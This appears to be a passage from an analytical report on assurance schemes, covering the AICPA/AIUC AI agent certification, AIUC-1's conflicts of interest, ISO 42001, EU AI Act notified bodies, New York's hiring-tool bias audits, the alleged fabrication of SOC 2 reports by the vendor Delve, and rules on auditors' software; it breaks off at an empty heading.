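In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is in pilot, and the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, expects a full launch in early 2027. EisnerAmper, an accounting firm whose partners helped to develop the certification, calls it "SOC 2 + AIUC-1" in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

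The name suggests that the accountants examine the company's controls while AIUC attacks the agent. For the refund agent, accountants might check that only authorised staff can change its spending limit, and AIUC might test whether customers can talk it into breaking its rules.

Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that SOC 2 "is not a certification" but a report that a licensed accountant signs, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. AIUC's certificate has no comparable professional rules behind it. A buyer who sees both names on one product could easily assume that the accountant's high level of assurance covers the agent's behaviour.

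Whether it does depends on what the accountant's opinion is about. The accountant could give an opinion that the developer has AIUC test its agent every quarter and acts on the results. Records of the tests and repairs would support that opinion even if the tests were poor. An opinion that the agent resists improper requests would be far more useful to the retailer, but the accountant would then have to decide whether AIUC's prompts, scoring and pass mark were good enough. If the joint reports don't state which kind of opinion the accountant has given, readers may assume the stronger one.

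*A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, had already argued for accountants as evaluators of AI, based on their "credibility and skill sets". Accountants have good claims to both in evidence, independence and controls. But measuring a judge model's error rate is a different skill, and vouching for a test is risky for a profession that can't assess it.

Accountants also use products that AIUC has certified. Fieldguide sells AI agents for audit and advisory work, and Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate in May. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* argues that testing an agent that drafts audit working papers shows how it will behave when something unusual happens, while a vendor's policies don't. That is a fair argument for testing, but an agent could resist every attack and still select the wrong invoices for an auditor to examine.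 An accounting firm would need separate evidence that the agent does audit work well.

KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an internal tool that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work and other uses. CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying the certificate is "evidence of rigor, but it doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". BlackLine, whose platform handles companies' financial operations, also received a certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Accounting firms now both audit for AIUC and hold its certificates, and their professional body is an AIUC partner. These ties are not improper, but they leave fewer people in the profession with a reason to look for faults in AIUC's tests.

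### One company with four jobs

The most serious criticism of AIUC-1 concerns AIUC's combination of roles. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that a company that writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance has a conflict of interest at every step. It can write requirements that its own tests are good at checking and set a pass mark that keeps developers coming back. Each certificate also creates a possible insurance customer. Zeltser compares this to rated companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

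In Zeltser's summary, AIUC's founders answer that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC bears the losses if it certifies and insures a bad agent. This is a better answer than a promise of integrity because it gives the company a financial reason to find faults. An insurer also learns from claims and can add the trick that caused a loss to later tests. An independent laboratory with no insurance business might never hear of that trick.

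How strong this discipline is depends on numbers. If reputation is left aside, AIUC gains by refusing to certify a weak agent only if

*b* × *s* × *L* > *R*,

where *b* is the chance that the developer buys AIUC's insurance, *s* is the share of claims that AIUC itself pays, *L* is the expected cost of claims from the weak agent, and *R* is the revenue AIUC loses by refusing.

In an invented case, a weak agent would cause $400,000 in expected claims, and refusing to certify it would cost AIUC $50,000 in revenue. If the developer is certain to buy insurance and AIUC pays every claim, certifying the agent has an expected cost to AIUC of $400,000, so refusal is the better choice. If only one developer in four buys insurance and AIUC pays 10 per cent of each claim, the expected cost falls to 0.25 × 0.10 × $400,000, or $10,000, and certifying the weak agent becomes profitable.

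AIUC may not pay most claims itself. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, an article from a careers site, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors and insurers take on risks. A company that arranges policies there may carry only a small share of the losses, or none. PowerToFly concludes that "the auditor has real skin in the game too", but AIUC's auditors review evidence and write reports, and Schellman's, Sensiba's and BSI's descriptions of that work don't mention auditors paying claims.

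Even an insurer that pays every claim can accept weak agents, because it can charge more to cover them. Suppose AIUC's tests show that one agent is three times as risky as another. AIUC could certify both, triple the premium for the first and lose nothing. It would then profit from measuring risk accurately in private, while the retailer would see two identical certificates. Better loss data wouldn't fix this weakness in the founders' reply, but publishing the scores or the premiums would.

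Insurance also pays only for harms that lead to claims. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds to honest customers may cost them $30 each, and few will sue. The developer's policy might never pay out, so claims would give AIUC no reason to test for wrongful refusals.

Loss records will take a long time to provide much evidence about the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of certified agents and 2 per cent of similar uncertified ones lead to a claim each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year. With only 100 in each group, the expected difference would be one claim against two, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The researcher would also need to allow for the fact that careful developers may be more likely to seek certificates.

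AIUC could provide some evidence sooner by publishing the share of claims it pays and the share of certificate holders that buy its insurance, which would show whether the financial discipline is substantial. It could also publish how many agents fail their first test, how many never get a certificate, and how often an auditor has found against an agent that passed AIUC's tests. If auditors have never done so in hundreds of cases, their review probably adds little to the test result. None of these figures would show that the tests are valid. To show that, someone outside AIUC would have to give it agents with known faults and count how many it caught.

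Korman's argument shows that AIUC has reasons to be lenient, but not that it has been. The founders, in reply, point to a real incentive to be strict, though its size is unknown. A buyer who can't see the figures should give the insurance little weight as evidence that an agent is safe, and give more weight to the test results.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC says that "the institution, not the assessor or tool provider, decides" whether an agent's risks are acceptable. It also wants the institution to have a report with the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, and the remaining risks. With such a report, a retailer could make a reasonable decision about the refund agent, which it could not do with the certificate alone.

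### ISO certificates separate the roles but test less

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, cover how a developer manages AI. The standard's controls require an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The auditor of the refund agent's maker would therefore check that the company has a testing plan, follows it and acts on the results. A company could pass all three checks and still sell an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, if its own criteria allow that.

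The rules for certification bodies are much stricter about roles than anything in the published accounts of AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, on top of the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under the general rules, a certification body may not offer consultancy on management systems. It may outsource parts of its work, but it remains responsible for them and must ensure the outside firm is competent and impartial. It may not outsource the decision to grant a certificate.

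If the ban on consultancy applied to AIUC-1, AIUC would have trouble meeting it, because by Schellman's account AIUC helps developers write missing policies and then certifies them. Schellman, the auditor, says it acts "as an independent assessor only, not as a consultant or advisor", but AIUC advises developers and also signs the certificate.

But the ISO rules achieve this separation in a scheme where the certificate doesn't depend on a behavioural test, so a validity problem hardly arises. If the developer uses a vendor's tool with 40 per cent sensitivity, the auditor may still record that the developer tests its agents regularly. A competent auditor should ask how the developer knows the tool works, but doesn't have to base the certificate on the tool's score.

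Some firms separately sell the model testing that certification leaves out. *Coalfire Earns ANAB Accreditation for ISO 42001, Advancing Global AI Governance Standards* (Young, 2025) describes how Coalfire pairs ISO/IEC 42001 certification with testing of the client's models. The accreditation covers only the certification of the management system, so a buyer who sees "accredited" next to "model testing" has to find out whether the word applies to the testing or the certification.

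### The EU makes the signer responsible

Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority, must assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Article 31 requires notified bodies to have enough competence of their own to evaluate work that outside parties do for them. They must also keep staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, data and computing, and may not provide consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

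Under Article 33, a notified body that uses a subcontractor must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the national authority and get the provider's agreement. It takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's work. A notified body could therefore hire a company like AIUC to attack a system, but it would need people who could recognise a bad test.

The Act also requires a notified body to carry out adequate tests itself if, when assessing a system's technical documentation, it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests. The published accounts of AIUC-1 describe no equivalent power for its auditor.

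Testing software may fall into a gap between these rules. If a vendor runs the test for the notified body, the vendor looks like a subcontractor, and Article 33 applies. If the notified body licenses the same software and runs it on its own computers, the vendor has arguably just supplied equipment, even though the prompts, judge model and pass mark are identical. Article 31 would still require the notified body to be competent, but nobody would have to check whether the vendor meets that article's requirements.

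These duties apply to only some AI products. The refund agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk. Providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body, including most systems for hiring, education and credit. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but notified bodies have most of their work ahead of them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics and hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It will be some time before anyone can say whether notified bodies can evaluate the tests they buy.

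### New York prescribes the calculation

New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, leaves less to the auditor or a vendor. Employers need a new bias audit every year and must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The city's rules then fix the measure. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

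impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 180 women, the selection rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 25/30, or 0.83. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Anyone with the counts can repeat the calculation, so a buyer doesn't have to trust a secret scoring rule. The rules set no pass mark, so an auditor can report a ratio of 0.83 without deciding whether it is acceptable.

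A public formula can still measure the wrong thing. When a tool scores candidates, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 top-scoring candidates, 18 of them could be men and two women. The ratio of actual selection rates would then be 2/18, or 0.11, and the audit would still be correct under the rules.

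The data raises a similar problem. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' results, even if its own applicants differ from theirs. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. Deciding whether such data resembles the employer's applicants takes judgment, because no formula can determine it.

This arrangement gives the auditor less discretion than AIUC-1 does, which limits both the auditor's mistakes and the auditor's usefulness. If the formula misses a problem, the city is at fault. Because the formula is public, critics can point to its use of the median and propose something better. AIUC can improve its tests every quarter without waiting for a public rule to change, but outsiders can't criticize its scoring rule in the same way because they haven't seen it.

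### The tools auditors lack

A formula or an attack test helps once someone has decided which harm to look for. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 435 audit tools in the 2025 version of their study, up from 390 in an earlier version. They found that many of these tools help to set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer help auditors discover harms or get anyone to act on the findings.

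The researchers concluded that the available tools don't support the full range of auditors' work, and recommended building more than evaluation tools. This fits AIUC-1, where auditors receive attacks already developed from harms that AIUC chose. For the refund agent, a tool for discovering harms might collect shoppers' complaints and group them by what went wrong. It could reveal that the agent often refuses honest customers whose parcels arrived damaged. AIUC says it builds its scenarios from real incidents, so it has presumably done some of this work. An auditor would need to see the list of incidents to know what AIUC left out.

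## What did the SOC 2 market show about reliance on compliance platforms?

Accountants were signing SOC 2 reports with the help of vendors' software well before anyone certified an AI agent. SOC reports date from 2011, and dozens of vendors now sell tools for obtaining them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. The software gathers evidence about a company's controls, and an independent accountant should then judge that evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one vendor, Delve, of also writing the accountants' conclusions. Delve denies the accusation.

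### How a SOC 2 examination works

A company that wants a SOC 2 report identifies the risks to its customers' data and adopts controls to address them. For example, the maker of the refund agent might require that anyone who leaves the company loses access to its systems within a day. The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria set out what the controls have to achieve. The criteria cover security by default, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

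A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months, so the auditor has to test them. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, a podcast episode by a former compliance officer, McKenzie gives an example. A company says it recovers laptops from people who leave, and 117 people left during the period. The auditor picks some rows from the list of leavers and asks when each laptop came back. The company doesn't know in advance which rows the auditor will pick. McKenzie says the question often leads to a brief silence and "some terrified Slack messaging".

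Management writes the report's description of the system and signs an assertion that it is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion and describes the test of each control and the result. A report can list exceptions, such as two laptops that were never returned, and still contain a favourable opinion.

Before the auditor arrives, a compliance platform stores the company's policies, collects evidence from its cloud accounts and staff records, and maps each piece of evidence to the criteria it supports. For example, a record that 48 of 50 laptops have encrypted disks appears next to the relevant security requirement. Most vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign the report, but many introduce their customers to a firm that can. The vendor may therefore have chosen the controls, the evidence and the auditor.

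### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through this process in days rather than months. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that signed whatever the company wrote. DeepDelver, who claims to work for a Delve customer, compared notes with people at other customers.

DeepDelver's main evidence was a spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible and linked to draft audit reports. Someone anonymously emailed hundreds of customers about it in December 2025. DeepDelver searched the text of 575 files, including 81 forms for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and 494 SOC 2 reports. The same awkward sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

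That number sounds worse than it is, because the 493 reports share a sentence but may not be identical overall. The sentence comes from the system description, which management writes, and companies that start from the same template will share sentences. The template could even be accurate for most of them.

The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. In every one, the auditor could not test four controls because the events that would trigger them had supposedly never happened: a security incident, a significant change to key personnel, a cyber incident relevant to the company's insurance, and the loss of a customer whose data the company would have had to delete.

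For the last of these, if each of the 259 companies independently had a 99 per cent chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none lost any would be about 7 per cent. If each had a 95 per cent chance, it would be about one in 600,000. Some startups have hardly any customers to lose, but it is hard to believe that an auditor asked all 259 companies and got the same answer.

DeepDelver also claims that the conclusions came before the evidence. Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results, although the customer had not yet supplied a description of its system, a network diagram or a signature. This isn't conclusive by itself, because an auditor could have seen other evidence, or the results could have been placeholders for an auditor to replace. To address the second possibility, DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that customers had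 published, and found no change except the auditor's digital signature.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, gives a different account. Delve says it collects information, gives auditors a dashboard for reviewing evidence, and provides a draft report for customers to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. According to Delve, the report templates come from auditors, and overlap is normal when many companies adopt the same controls. It describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points that customers must review and change.

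This is a reasonable explanation for the shared sentence. Shared controls could also explain identical test procedures, and even identical results when nothing went wrong. But they don't explain why all 259 companies kept every customer, and Delve's response did not address the four untested controls.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, then apologised to customers for the inconvenience and said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows", but didn't explain what that automation had done. The statement also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and used it for a smear campaign of fabricated claims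 and material taken out of context. Files from a hostile source need careful checking, but Kaushik did not identify any of the draft reports as forged.

A reporter for Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* contacted the 11 clients named in the post, and none of the handful that replied defended Delve. McKenzie found the accusations credible, though the podcast has carried advertisements for Vanta, a possible competitor. No official finding or criminal charge against Delve appears to have followed by early December 2026. An investigator could settle much of the dispute by asking the auditors for their working papers, which should show whom they questioned and what they examined.

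### Most reliance involves no fraud

If DeepDelver is right, companies gave their customers reports of tests that nobody had performed. That would be fraud, and better software wouldn't have prevented it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the reports.

An honest auditor can depend on a platform in a more ordinary way, by adopting its test plan, which is lawful if the auditor has considered whether the plan suits the client. Suppose the refund agent's maker uses a platform to check that people who leave lose their access within a day. The platform finds 40 leavers in the staff records and confirms that all 40 lost access on time. But 12 contractors also left, and five of them can still log in. The platform missed them because they appear only in the finance department's payment records. It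 reports 100 per cent, but the true figure is 47 out of 52, or about 90 per cent.

Nobody in this example has lied, and the software has worked as its designers intended. The auditor could choose 25 of the 40 leavers at random, check each by hand and find nothing wrong. To find the error, the auditor has to question whether the list is complete and ask who else had access. Accountants know how to do this because incomplete lists are an old problem in auditing. The platform's list is also easier to check than a judge model's scores, since anyone can compare it with the payment records.

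### The case for platforms

Traditional evidence for SOC 2 isn't very good either. Clients used to send dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, each showing one setting at one moment. A platform that reads settings every day can show that a company turned off two-step login for three weeks in May, even if it was back on when the auditor arrived in December. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told Journal of Accountancy that the tools had shown accountants how to use modern technology with clients, "assuming they maintain quality".

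Platforms can also check everything instead of a sample. Suppose the refund agent's maker changed its code 1,000 times in a year, and 20 of the changes went live without a second person's approval. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the 20, while a platform that checks all 1,000 changes can find all of them.

The platform will find the 20 improper changes only if its rule is right. If programmers approved their own changes in those 20 cases and the platform accepts any approval, it will miss all 20 every year. An auditor who reads 25 changes still has a 40 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Testing every change removes the risk that a sample misses the problem, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the rule, which affects every customer of the platform. The auditor would do best to use the platform for all 1,000 changes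 and also read a few personally.

Lower cost matters because small companies now need these reports. McKenzie explains that a company seeking its own SOC 2 report asks its suppliers for theirs, and that purchasing software has automated the request. A startup may therefore need a report to win a $15,000 trial contract with another startup, which it would have to turn down if an examination cost $30,000. Automation can reduce that cost honestly by replacing clerical work. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, from the accounting firm Boulay, accepts this as a benefit.

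A low enough price implies that somebody has skipped the work. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, its software, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Even if the software and both audits had been free, the specialists would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

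### How the accountants responded

The profession had begun to worry before the Delve accusations. In the February article, Linton said that "fast and easy" reports might be lower in quality and less objective. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Some vendors promised "compliance" within hours, although SOC 2 examinations don't use that term. The vendors replied that they were making SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. Both sides have money at stake, since Linton and O'Brien work for firms that compete with cheap, high-volume auditors.

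In April the AICPA published guidance on contracts between auditors and vendors, *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026). An accompanying Journal of Accountancy article, *SOC engagements*, explains how particular contract terms can threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow the standards. The cases below are invented, but each illustrates a term or practice that the article discusses.

An auditor may depend on one vendor for referrals. If 200 of a firm's 250 clients come from the same platform and each pays $5,000 a year, displeasing the vendor could cost the firm $1 million a year. Losing one client over an unfavourable report would cost only $5,000. The firm therefore has far more reason to please the vendor than any single client, even if the vendor never asks for anything.

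The vendor may set the auditor's fee. Suppose it sells software and an examination together for $6,000 and passes $1,500 to the auditor. At $150 an hour, that pays for ten hours of work, regardless of the client's risks. The guidance requires auditors to set the fee using their own professional judgment. They may account for time they save by knowing the tool well, but can't use the vendor's other services to justify the fee. If either the auditor or the vendor pays the other for referrals, the auditor may also have to tell the client in writing.

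Deadlines and limits on scope can do similar damage. A contract might require a report within ten days, and the auditor might discover on the eighth day that the list of people who have left the company omits contractors. Or the vendor's standard package might cover the main customer database but not its backups, which hold the same customer addresses. An auditor who can't extend the deadline or add the backups has lost control of the examination.

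Some terms make it harder to obtain evidence or discuss it. If the vendor charges $500 for another month of logs, an auditor who suspects a problem has to pay to investigate it. If the vendor may sit in on meetings, an engineer may hesitate to admit that they accepted the platform's ready-made risk assessment without reading it. A non-disparagement clause could stop an auditor from telling the client about a fault in the platform, such as marking laptops as encrypted without checking them.

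Marketing can also compromise an auditor. A vendor that promises a "100% pass rate" has announced the conclusion before the examination starts. The auditor remains responsible for claims the vendor makes on the auditor's behalf. Under the guidance, the auditor should decline or stop the work if safeguards can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level.

The AICPA then asked peer reviewers, the outside accountants who examine a selection of a firm's work, to look for signs of excessive reliance. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert issued in May, which warned that reviewers often can't detect the problem from a single SOC 2 file. If a reviewer finds unreasonable timelines or other warning signs, they may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them. If identical reports, risk assessments, sample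 sizes and tests show that the firm ignored its clients' particular risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning it falls materially short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review completed work.

From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and help them choose files. A subject specialist already checks some reviewers' conclusions under an enhanced oversight programme.

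Five files are plenty for spotting a template that a firm uses for every client. If only one in five of its reports comes from the template, a random selection of five has about a 26 per cent chance of including two or more templated reports to compare. Reviewers therefore need to know which clients came through which platform. Comparing text will also become less useful if vendors use language models to vary the wording of each report. A reviewer would learn more by picking a control, such as promptly removing access for employees who leave, and asking how the auditor knew the list of leavers was complete.

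Peer reviewers also do little to examine the platform an accounting firm uses, although accountants have a separate procedure for examining vendors' audit materials. If 30 firms use a platform that overlooks contractors, reviewers may have to find the same fault 30 times. They would find it sooner if they shared what they learned about each platform.

The rules for SOC 2 reports may also change. The AICPA is taking comments on new Trust Services Criteria until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). It would be useful to require companies to name the platform they used, and auditors could state which results they checked without it. A buyer who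 reads about a fault in a platform could then tell which reports it affects.

### Platform and auditor under one roof

Some companies, such as Thoropass, market their compliance platform and audits as a single service. The accounting firm that signs the audit report may be legally separate from such a company but share staff, technology or owners with it.

When one company sells both the compliance platform and the audit, the auditor has a stake in the software. A customer might pay $15,000 a year for the platform and $10,000 for the audit, so an auditor who upsets the customer risks losing both fees. An auditor who reports a fault in the platform is also criticizing their own colleagues' work. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a firm with an interest in this market, compares the SOC 2 industry to the accounting firm that collapsed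 after the Enron scandal. The comparison is an opinion about incentives and provides no evidence that combined providers do worse audits.

AICPA guidance allows some such arrangements. If the vendor belongs to the auditor's network, the auditor must consider the vendor's interests and its relationships with clients. The rule is stricter when the vendor is a "responsible party" for what the auditor examines, for example when the vendor monitors security alerts for the client and the report covers that monitoring. The auditor must then be independent of the vendor as well as the client, and an auditor in the same business would struggle to show that.

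The best argument for having the platform company do the audits itself is that a separate auditor may be no more independent and know much less about the software. A firm that gets 200 of its 250 clients from one platform is formally independent but relies on that platform for most of its business, and it can't read the platform's code or demand a correction. An auditor inside the company can ask an engineer why the software overlooks contractors and have the rule fixed for every customer. A customer with a complaint can also hold one company responsible, instead of dealing with a vendor and an auditor who blame each other.

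This reply is more convincing about competence than about candour. Suppose the auditor discovers that the platform has overlooked contractors for two years, and the business has already issued 500 reports that relied on it. Fixing the rule is easy, but telling 500 customers that their reports may be wrong could ruin the business, and the person best placed to discover the fault works there. A separate auditor would have less to lose by speaking up, unless that auditor had signed most of the 500 reports.

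The AICPA is reconsidering how outside investment and technology affect auditors' independence. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, wanted the AICPA to hear more from technology companies. These companies could explain what an auditor can learn from inside a platform. The AICPA will face similar questions in its joint certification with AIUC, where accountants work alongside a company that sells the tests.

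Where one provider supplies both the compliance platform and the audit reports, a practical safeguard would be to have an unrelated firm repeat some of the tests each year, using customers' original records instead of the platform's dashboard. If that firm found five contractors with working passwords that the platform had missed, the provider would have to correct the affected reports as well as the software.

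## Do financial auditors check their software, and do they defer to it?

ISQM 1, the international standard on how accounting firms manage the quality of their work, requires firms to make sure that the software they use to audit companies' financial statements is suitable. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has looked at how large firms do this. According to its *Thematic Review* (2025), the British version of the standard requires a firm to set objectives for obtaining or developing appropriate technology, and for introducing, maintaining and using it properly. The technology may come from the firm itself, its global network or an outside provider.

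Suppose an accounting firm audits a wholesaler that made 200,000 sales last year. The firm uses a tool that compares each invoice with the delivery record and the customer's payment, and lists the sales that don't match. Even if a vendor designed and tested the tool, the firm has to satisfy itself that the tool suits the audit.

### Hiring a specialist and buying a tool

An auditor who can't value a bank's loans may bring in a valuation specialist. ISA 620, the international standard on using such experts, requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, and whether the specialist's methods and findings are reasonable. The auditor makes these judgments about a particular person on a particular audit. A specialist who helped the bank design its loan models last year might be highly competent but not objective enough for this audit.

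A central team at the accounting firm usually checks a tool once, and every audit team relies on the result. The FRC observed in its 2020 review, *The use of Technology in the audit of financial statements*, that a firm can shift most of the burden of following auditing standards to its central team by writing guidance on when and how to use a tool. The partner who signs the audit opinion remains responsible for it.

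It makes sense to check software centrally. Conventional software handles the same data the same way every time, so one thorough test is more useful than 300 hurried ones, and engineers are better at testing it than partners are. But while the partner on the wholesaler's audit can call a specialist and ask how they reached a figure, that partner may know nothing about the invoice tool except that it is on the approved list.

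ISQM 1's objective for technology also has no equivalent of the question about objectivity. Suppose a vendor sells the wholesaler its bookkeeping system for $200,000 a year and sells the auditor a $5,000 tool for checking the records. If the bookkeeping system sometimes duplicates invoices, the vendor has a reason not to build a test for duplicates. An auditor would question a specialist who had such ties to the client. In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on how firms can stay independent while using technology, including AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

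### What the American rules cover

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, deals with audit technology in several standards. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) apply when auditors use software to analyse electronic records, whether their firm bought or built the software. The amendments cover fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so if a company's fiscal year is the calendar year, the first audit under the new rules is the one for 2026, which its auditor will finish in early 2027.

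The PCAOB found that some auditors did not properly evaluate the items their analysis flagged, or the reliability of information from the client. It also heard that some auditors avoided this kind of analysis because they were unsure whether the standards allowed it. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Williams called it "equally important" to address this reluctance, since the analysis might be a more effective way to obtain evidence.

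The amendments cover how to use a tool's output in more detail than how to check that the tool works well. Suppose 50 of the wholesaler's sales are wrong. The tool lists 300 sales, of which 30 are wrong and 270 have harmless explanations, such as an order that went out on two lorries. The auditor has to investigate the listed sales and consider what they reveal about misstatements, controls and risks. An auditor who does this perfectly will find the 30 errors on the list, but will find the other 20 only through some other test.

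The PCAOB states that the amendments don't address AI or how a firm evaluates whether its tools are appropriate. It refers readers to QC 1000, its new standard on firms' quality control, which includes responsibilities for technology. QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026. Older interim standards apply until then because the PCAOB had earlier postponed it. In September the PCAOB (2026) adopted changes to QC 1000, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but kept the effective date.

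The PCAOB's rule on confirmations requires auditors to find out much more about an outside technology company. To check that the wholesaler has $3 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank directly. Many auditors now send such requests through an electronic intermediary. If the wholesaler could tamper with the messages, it could fake the bank's answer.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor must understand the intermediary's controls against interception and alteration, and determine whether they are well designed and working. The auditor must also assess whether the client could override those controls, perhaps because it owns part of the intermediary. The auditor should not use the intermediary if the client could override the controls, or if the controls don't work and the auditor can't address the risk by other means.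 An auditor who tests the controls in March and sends requests in December has to consider what changed in between.

These are close to the questions an auditor asks about a specialist's competence and objectivity. A similar rule for AI certification would require the auditor to examine the company that tests the agent, including any business it does with the agent's developer. But a confirmation service only has to deliver a message unchanged, and an auditor with doubts can contact the bank another way. It is much harder to check whether a judge model has labelled 1,000 replies correctly.

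Standards can take a long time to catch up with how auditors work. The PCAOB replaced a confirmation standard that was more than 30 years old, partly because auditors had started using intermediaries. The AICPA, which sets standards for audits of private companies, updated its own confirmation standard in May 2026. Firms don't have to follow it until 15 December 2028 but may adopt it early, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA’s Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*.

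### How a large firm approves a tool

The FRC's 2025 review covered the six largest audit firms in the UK: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The FRC asked them for information in April 2024 and met them that summer. It calls their process for approving tools "certification", but the firm or its network carries it out without an outside certification body.

An auditor who wants an invoice-matching tool would first check the firm's list of existing tools. If none is suitable, the firm needs a business case before it builds or buys one. The firms generally look to their global network before doing either. If the network has nothing, most would rather develop a tool than buy one, partly because that lets them control its design.

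Before release, the firm tests whether the tool works as intended. A central team might read the code, or run the tool on 500 invoices for which the right answers are already known. Specialists in the firm's audit methods help decide how auditors may use the results. Auditors might use a list of mismatched invoices only to decide where to look, or they might count it as evidence that the remaining sales are genuine. Firms often try a tool on a few audits before releasing it to everyone, and some choose lower-risk audits for the trial.

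Each audit team then has to check that the data it puts into the tool is complete and accurate. Some firms' certification documents didn't state this explicitly. If the wholesaler's sales file omits everything sold through its website, a tool that works correctly will match the remaining invoices and report no problem. A SOC 2 platform can similarly miss contractors who aren't in the staff records.

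The firm keeps its certification records centrally, and the FRC doesn't expect them in each audit file. This saves a lot of copying, but it also means that a partner could sign the wholesaler's audit opinion without seeing how many of the 500 test invoices the tool got wrong.

When the firms do buy from a vendor, they consider its controls, data security and confidentiality, and may use questionnaires or reports from other auditors to assess them. A SOC 2 report could reassure the firm that the wholesaler's customer list is safe with the vendor, but would provide little evidence of how many bad invoices the tool misses. One firm said it might run trials with several vendors before choosing, which would give it much better evidence of this.

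These six firms can probably check their software most easily, because most of their tools come from their own networks. The FRC notes that other firms are more likely to buy tools from vendors. A firm with 40 auditors and no programmers can't read the code of a commercial product, and the vendor has little reason to show it to a small customer. ICAEW, a British professional body that inspects audits, mentions firms that add their own templates and guidance to a commercial platform in *Audit monitoring insights 2026* (2026). Some firms have built IT teams that vet new or updated applications, while others assess their audit technology in their annual ISQM review.

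### What the six firms were missing

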